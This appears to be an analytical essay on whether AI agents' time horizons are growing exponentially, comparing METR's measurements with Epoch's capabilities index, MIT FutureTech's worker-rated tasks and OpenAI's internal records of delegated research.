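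Every model should run in at least two scaffolds, say ReAct and Triframe, so that the trend doesn't depend on which models suit one of them. Budgets should be shares of the human's pay, perhaps one thirty-second, one eighth and one half, with all prices taken from a single date. Each budget needs its own runs, because cutting a long run short is not the same as giving a model a smaller budget. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who has a day. Another set of runs could allow the usual tools but limit written reasoning to the minimum each model permits.

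If the doubling time were 131 days when METR tuned each model as usual, but 200 days when every model ran under the same conditions, about a third of the measured growth would have come from how METR ran the models. If the doubling time stayed near 131 days at every budget, better scaffolds and higher spending could explain very little of the growth. Using the same tasks for every model matters because the usual uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction would otherwise hide most of the scaffold effects METR has found.

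Some of the older models are no longer available, including the first GPT-4 and o1-preview, which METR had to measure on the TH1.1 tasks with its old software before their developer withdrew them. Models with public weights would be a safer choice for testing the early part of the trend, because anyone can keep running them. Even those would need adjustments, because McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold starts summarising at 130,000 tokens, more than many models of 2023 could read at once. An experimenter would have to either lower that limit for every model, which handicaps the new ones, or let each model use its full context window and treat the difference in window size as part of the model.

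## Whether other benchmarks show the same growth

Nearly every result so far depends on METR's tasks and its figures for how long those tasks take people. If tests built in other ways showed the same growth rate, the trend would be much less likely to be an artefact, because several unrelated methods would have to err in the same direction and by about the same amount.

Agreement is worth much less if the tests share their flaws. Suppose each benchmark measures the growth rate with some error, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ (rho). The average of n benchmarks is then as reliable as the average of

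n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

benchmarks with unrelated errors. If ρ is zero, nine benchmarks count as nine. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and no number of further benchmarks of the same kind would bring the total to 2.

### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest comparison of time horizons and covers nine existing benchmarks. METR worked mainly from published scores and ran almost no new experiments.

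When METR had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted a success curve much as usual, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, where each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and chose the horizon at which the predicted overall score matched the real one. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method. On competitive programming, where the real slope is much steeper, it overstated the growth rate.

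| Field | Source of the human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | mostly timed attempts | about 4 months |
| Mathematics contest (Mock AIME) | an author's estimate | about 3 months |
| Science questions, other mathematics, competitive programming | experts' annotations, or an author's own times | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | recorded human demonstrations | similar to the fields above |
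| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | distance at an assumed speed | about 20 months |

The lengths of the time horizons differed far more between fields than their growth rates did. The best horizons in software, science and mathematics ranged from 50 to just over 200 minutes, while those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a field with horizons 50 times shorter is about two years behind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

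Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of that gap. OSWorld's developers found them in more than 75% of the failures they sampled. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, which gives models the text of a web page instead of an image.

METR left video, another outlier, out of its main analysis after concluding that a video's length is too weakly related to a question's difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR excluded any benchmark where, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

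METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The individual doubling times are much less certain, because they depend on how widely the times humans need for the tasks are spread. For the mathematics contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then divided each time by the estimated share of good contestants who would solve the question, which fell from 98% for the first question to 10% for the last. This raised the ratio of the longest time to the shortest from 5 to 49, making the spread 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Without this step, the contest's doubling time would be roughly seven months instead of three. METR did not make the same adjustment to its own tasks.

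### Witkin's objection

A reader of Witkin's critique cited this study against it. Witkin replied in the comments at Transformer that the other benchmarks have many of the same problems as METR's: annotators often guessed the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading AI companies train hard for all of them. Witkin argued that, with "too many correlated sources of error", the benchmarks can't be used to confirm one another, and that METR's chart should not change anyone's views at all.

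Critics are right that the task times are guesses, but that doesn't explain why the benchmarks' doubling times agree. Different people made the guesses using different methods, and nothing suggests that they all distorted the time scale equally. A few of the guesses are less independent than they look. Thomas Kwa, for instance, set the times for one mathematics benchmark by answering 28 questions himself. Even so, bad guesses should make the doubling times less similar.

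Targeted training is the more serious problem, because it biases every benchmark in the same direction. METR accepts much of this, and adds that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields that are about to progress. Driving, the only measure in the study that isn't a benchmark, improved slowest, as Witkin would predict. But this is weak evidence, because the data came partly from drivers' own reports, those drivers may have used the system only where they trusted it, and Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

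The study therefore supports exponential growth well beyond software on tasks that a program can check, but it provides little evidence about other work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly need skills that none of these benchmarks test.

### An index without human times

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, using the item-response theory described earlier. This measures progress without timing people. A model needn't take every benchmark. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two are in difficulty. Epoch can then place an old model that took only the easy benchmark on the same scale as a new model that took only the hard one.

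Epoch's units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian note that giving up an outside unit such as human time lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. Lewis's objection that equal steps on a scale may not be equal gains also applies here.

The index does not use human completion times, so errors in METR's timings cannot affect it. But targeted training can affect the index as well as METR's results, since developers train for many of the benchmarks in the index.

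### The test for a break in the trend

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether four measures were accelerating: its index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. It fitted eight kinds of growth curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the early data, measured how well that curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

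Growth had sped up on the index, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three together, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test establishes the speed-up but not its exact shape.

Progress on WeirdML V2 had not sped up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate change. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much outside programming and mathematics, which dominate the other three measures.

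The size and date of the break depend on how Epoch draws the lines:

| Epoch's analysis | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, break in April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Index, reasoning models compared with others | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| METR's time horizon, break in October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |

The ratios for the April and October breaks come from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which cautions that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The comparison by type of model comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 update.

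The scores in that update suggest that reasoning models were not the whole cause. From the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the best score rose by only 2.6 points, or about 2 a year. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, neither of which is a reasoning model, it rose by 8.8 points, or about 11 a year. The trend line for models without reasoning is flat largely because it includes the slow period after GPT-4. METR's horizon also barely grew during that period, so the plateau was probably real. How flat it was is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

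### The index in late 2026

Epoch extended its trend for reasoning models and projected a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of that interval. The score is six points above the projection, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

Part of that lead may come from changes to the scale, because Epoch re-estimates the scores as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but the November newsletter gave it 169. If revisions raised Fable 5.2's score by a similar amount, they would account for half of its lead over the September projection. The best model in August was also two points below the trend line, so one high score three months later is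 weak evidence of a new acceleration.

Other evidence of an acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's index growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

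METR suggested that the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. Epoch's public scores give weaker evidence of a speed-up. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from February 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then until June 2026. No model had beaten the June record by mid-August, and including those two months lowers the later rate to about 14. The 1.4 is therefore a better guide than the 1.9 to the field as a whole, though even that speed-up is uncertain.

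### Converting index points into hours

Because METR's horizons become unreliable for the strongest models, it is tempting to convert their index scores into hours. The usual conversion is a straight line:

log₂ h = u + v × score

Here h is the horizon, v is the number of doublings per index point, and u sets the level. The first GPT-4 scores 126.2 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and has a horizon of 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubles 7.7 times over 28.8 points, or once every 3.7 points. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 98 days.

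This is close to METR's estimates for the period since 2024, but it doesn't confirm them, because the conversion to hours is based on METR's own time horizons. Any error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans therefore carries over. The conversion also assumes that an index point corresponds to the same number of doublings at every score, which is only roughly true even between the two models that define the line. For o1, which scores 142.7, the line gives a horizon of 74 minutes, about twice METR's estimate of 38.

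For models that METR has not measured well, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Lee's score of 166 implies a horizon of about 92 hours for GPT-6 Astra, more than double the reported working week. But the same method gives about 45 hours if Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, which is METR's figure without the public tasks.

The conversion also assumes that newer models have the same balance of skills as older ones. Lee scored GPT-6 Astra separately on mathematics and software. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1. If both scores converted to time horizons in the same way, its mathematics horizon would be three times as long as its software horizon.

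These problems remain even though Nguyen and Fithian found a near-perfect match between ability scores and METR's horizons. They calculated the scores from METR's own tasks, so the match shows only that two methods agree on the same results. An index built from other benchmarks could still diverge from METR's horizons.

### Workers' ratings of ordinary tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the most independent study of horizons. The researchers selected 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They turned these into about 12,000 assignments and had 41 models attempt them. People with experience of the job estimated how long each assignment would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it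 was rated 7 or higher, meaning that a manager would accept it without edits.

This design avoids several of METR's weaknesses. Most of the tasks have nothing to do with software, and experienced workers, rather than a program, judge the answers. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimates for the same years.

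The doubling time is misleading here, as Mertens and colleagues themselves warn, because task length made so little difference to success. In their model,

doubling time = 0.301 × b / r

where b is the fall in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in task length, r is the rise in the log-odds per year, and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. They found a b of only 0.27, so the doubling time implies an r of about 0.36. Over fifteen months, that is enough to raise the success rate on a 90-minute task by ten percentage points. On a curve this flat, it also stretches the length at which models succeed 60% of the time from an hour and a half to about 70 hours.

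Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a slope, b, of 1.08. With that slope, the improvement they measured would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues' tasks would not have a meaningful horizon under METR's rule for leaving out benchmarks, because doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by less than 1.09.

Even for computing and mathematical occupations, b was only 0.29, so subject matter doesn't fully explain the flatness. Errors in the workers' time estimates probably account for some of it, and would make the doubling time too short. But to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. The format may also contribute, because every assignment had to be self-contained and the models could write at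 most 700 words, which can capture only part of what a person produces in several days of work.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year at almost every task length. This is a real improvement across ordinary work, but it is much more gradual than a doubling time of 2.7 months suggests. Six quarters of data are too few to show whether the improvement was speeding up.

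### Growth rate and acceleration together

METR's method is very unlikely to have created the growth, because horizons also grew exponentially on mathematics and science questions, and Epoch's index, which does not use human completion times, rose steadily. The doubling time varies between two and six months across most fields where answers can be checked, although some of that spread comes from guesswork about how long people take. Outside that group, Tesla's driving horizon doubled every 20 months, and horizons for models answering without written reasoning doubled about once a year.

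Epoch's index is better evidence of the 2024 acceleration than the cross-field study is. Errors in the estimated times of long tasks may have made METR's trend appear to accelerate, but they could not have affected Epoch's index or its mathematics index, and both began rising faster at about the same time as METR's horizon. Because mathematics benchmarks feed into both indices, they are closer to one additional piece of evidence than two.

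Heavier training on checkable tasks may be a common cause, and the steady line on WeirdML V2 fits that explanation. If so, the acceleration is real for such tasks but may be much weaker elsewhere. The benchmarks cannot show how much weaker, because nearly all of them consist of work that a program can score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

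## Records of AI systems doing real work

A model can improve quickly on METR's tasks and other benchmarks without improving as quickly at the work people are paid to do. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa lists several reasons why test tasks tend to overstate what AI systems can do. The tasks are self-contained and well defined, and they are seldom "messy", METR's word for tasks with complications such as a situation that changes during the work. Automatic scoring also inflates results, because the scoring program checks only what its author thought to check.

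### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect of messiness within their task set. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test, including a changing environment, limited resources and irreversible mistakes. Each HCAST or RE-Bench task scored one point for every feature it had. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

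Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, with success falling by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, success had risen at a similar rate in both, and they found no plateau in the messier group.

By the earlier relation between success rates and horizons, a loss of 8 percentage points shortens a horizon like GPT-5's by about a third. If the effect of messiness continued at the same strength, the horizon for work with a messiness score of 9 would be about a tenth of the horizon for METR's average task, and the horizon for work with a score of 15 would be about a hundredth. Nobody has measured the effect above a messiness score of 8, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large the gap between tests and real work could be.

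Time horizons in real work can grow as fast as those on the test even if they are much shorter. If the ratio between the two stays constant, both double at the same rate, and real work lags behind the test. With TH2's doubling time of about 110 days, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 18 months. If the gap instead doubled every year, the doubling time in real work would be 157 days, by the earlier rule that growth rates add. The comparison by Kwa and colleagues suggests a roughly constant gap, but only for models up to early 2025 and for tasks that were not very messy.

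The time horizon can also understate what agents do in practice. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These projects were very well specified, so they are evidence that length alone doesn't prevent agents from completing a project, but not that agents can handle vaguer work of the same length.

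### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025 METR examined how much automatic scoring leaves out by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting.

METR followed this in March 2026 with a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed fixes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the human work they also reject. Human contributors can normally revise their code after a review, but the models could not, so some of the rejected fixes may have been close to acceptable.

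If maintainers rejected half of all fixes that passed the tests, regardless of the task's length, a model could never succeed more than half the time, even on the easiest tasks, and it would have no 50% time horizon. Maintainers probably accept more of the simple fixes, so the model would have a horizon, but a much shorter one than its test results suggest. How fast that horizon grew would depend on how fast the acceptance rate improved as well as on how many more tests the models passed.

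### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of agents at work, based on its own researchers' use of coding agents. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains how the company measured success. An AI classifier examined the tasks that researchers had given to agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could determine.

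A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 18 November, with an updated method. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

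In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting these assisted successes gives a success rate more than twice the unassisted rate. The unassisted rate is the closer match to METR's test, which has no user who could step in. But it understates an agent's ability if a researcher interrupts it when it would have succeeded alone.

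Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably has the opposite effect. Checking whether a program runs is easier than judging whether a research plan was sensible, so the remaining tasks are likely to be those that are easier to check.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents succeeded unassisted 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, this gap would be as large as the one that a twentyfold difference in task length would produce, based on GPT-5's slope of success against length.

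If the agents had not improved and researchers had only swapped one of these kinds of work for the other, the share of monitoring would have had to rise by 43 percentage points to raise overall success by 23 points. A change that large within a single length band seems unlikely, though a smaller one could explain part of the rise in success.

The September post shows changes that could push success in either direction. Researchers used agents much more for monitoring runs, which agents do well, but they also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. The Rundown AI reports that by October agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. People usually delegate the most suitable work first, so the tasks they added later may have been harder, in which case the rise in success understates how much the agents improved.

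### From success rates to doublings

With the success curve from the first section, a rise in success on tasks of a fixed length converts into doublings of the horizon. If p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one,

doublings = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / (β ln 2)

The rise from 23% to 46% over seven months increases the log-odds by 1.05. Using GPT-5's slope of 0.81, taken from the horizons tdko relayed, this equals about 1.9 doublings, or one in just under four months. A flatter slope of 0.4 would give 3.8 doublings, or one in under two months.

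OpenAI's figures give a rough way to choose between these slopes, because tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter one. The difference in success between the two bands implies a slope of 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October. The average, 0.83, is close to GPT-5's slope, so 0.4 is probably too flat.

If the slope is fixed at 0.83 for both months, the two bands together imply a doubling about every 3.5 months. If the slope can differ between months, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. TH2's doubling time is 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. In these records, the horizon for unassisted research work grew about as fast as the horizon on METR's tests, or somewhat slower.

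The horizon of 2.2 hours is about one eighteenth of the working-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra. At TH2's rate of growth, this is a lag of about 15 months.

In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not imply a horizon of a few days, because an agent with a two-hour horizon can still complete such tasks sometimes, or often with guidance. Extending the October curve to tasks of three working days gives an unassisted success rate of about one in six.

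Agents can be useful even if their time horizon is short. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers can run several agents at once, throw away the failures and step in where an agent gets stuck, and the unassisted success rate doesn't reflect any of this.

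### Naam's comparison at 80% success

Naam uses the same OpenAI records to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, using the kind of conversion described in the previous section. The comparison uses horizons at 80% success and includes figures Google has published on its own internal work.

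For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. *AI 2027* in its original form is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

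The ratio of 33 compares a company's records with the horizon of a matching model, and the ratio of 133 compares them with the frontier, so the difference between the two does not show how fast the gap is growing. Naam's evidence for a widening gap is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Both findings are compatible with fast growth from a low level.

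Naam's slow growth at 80% may seem to contradict the fast growth calculated above for the 50% horizon. But the two bands in OpenAI's table can produce both results, because the implied curve became flatter between March and October:

| Calculated from OpenAI's two bands | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

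A flatter curve means that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. They began to complete work they previously couldn't, but became only slightly more reliable on work they could already do. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to delegate tasks without checking the results, and by this calculation it had hardly changed.

However, a small error in the slope changes both 80% horizons a lot, because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the bands cover. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only a few minutes. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks are better evidence about the 80% horizon, and Naam's estimate of 12 minutes suggests that it is very short.

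Errors in the classifier's time estimates could also shorten the 80% horizon. If the classifier often puts a six-hour task in the two-to-four-hour band, or the reverse, success will appear to depend less on task length than it does. Reducing a curve's slope from 0.81 to 0.5 cuts its 80% horizon to about a third, even if the 50% horizon doesn't change. Such errors could explain part of the 33-fold gap, but they could explain its growth only if the estimates had become less accurate.

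### Replies to Naam

Naam lists several replies, the first of which is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the ratio of 133. With GPT-5's slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of nearly 150 hours, more than three times the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

The smaller ratio is more reliable. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours at the same slope, which is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If the slope for METR's newest models is closer to 0.6, the 80% horizon is four hours and the ratio is 20. Replacing the conversion with METR's own measurement therefore leaves a 20- to 40-fold gap.

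Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, so records from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. This could narrow the gap between those records and the frontier, but it doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company with its own models. Anthropic's lead also looks too small to close that gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, which by the usual conversion means a horizon about two and a half times as long.

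Anthropic has published less evidence that would help settle the question. It reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure suggests that delegation is growing rapidly, but it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds at tasks of a given length. Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

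The remaining reply concerns impossible tasks. METR builds its tasks so that they have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done, or that nobody could do with the files and permissions available. If a share q of tasks is impossible, the success rate becomes

p = (1 − q) × σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where h is the agent's horizon on the tasks that are possible. Take an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.81. If one task in ten is impossible, its 50% horizon falls from 120 minutes to 91, while its 80% horizon falls from 22 minutes to 9. If one task in five is impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all, because it would have to succeed at every possible task however long.

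Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80% success without any weakness in the agents, but they are a poor explanation for a widening gap. If q and the slope stay fixed, impossible tasks shorten both horizons by a constant factor and don't change how fast they grow. To explain the widening, the share of impossible tasks would have to rise. This could happen if researchers delegated more ambitious tasks, but OpenAI's published success rates do not separate impossible tasks from ordinary failures.

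Of these replies, the one about impossible tasks weakens the comparison most, mainly at 80%. At 50%, where impossible tasks and errors in the slope matter less, the gap between OpenAI's records and METR's test is still about eighteenfold, which is within the range the messiness analysis would suggest for research work.

### Work with slow or unclear feedback

Most of the tasks behind OpenAI's success rates had outcomes that someone could check afterwards. But it may take months to discover whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, so there is less reason to expect the growth seen in programming.

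Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in their November 2026 update. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models failed on open-ended tasks.

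Complete failure at designing evaluations is strong evidence about models' present ability but almost none about how fast that ability is growing. Models before GPT-3.5 failed every one of METR's longer software tasks, and nobody could have predicted from those failures how quickly later models would improve. Zero successes in a small sample can also hide a modest ability. If METR had judged 20 designs, for instance, a model with a true success rate as high as 14% would still have had about a one in twenty chance of producing no successes. The philosophical task is more promising for measuring growth because models can fall short of people by different amounts.

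In interviews by OpenAI, its researchers also criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, which is a sign that this may be changing. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These are recollections about two models from one company, and Codex was said only to have helped with the insights, so they cannot be used to estimate a doubling time for research judgement.
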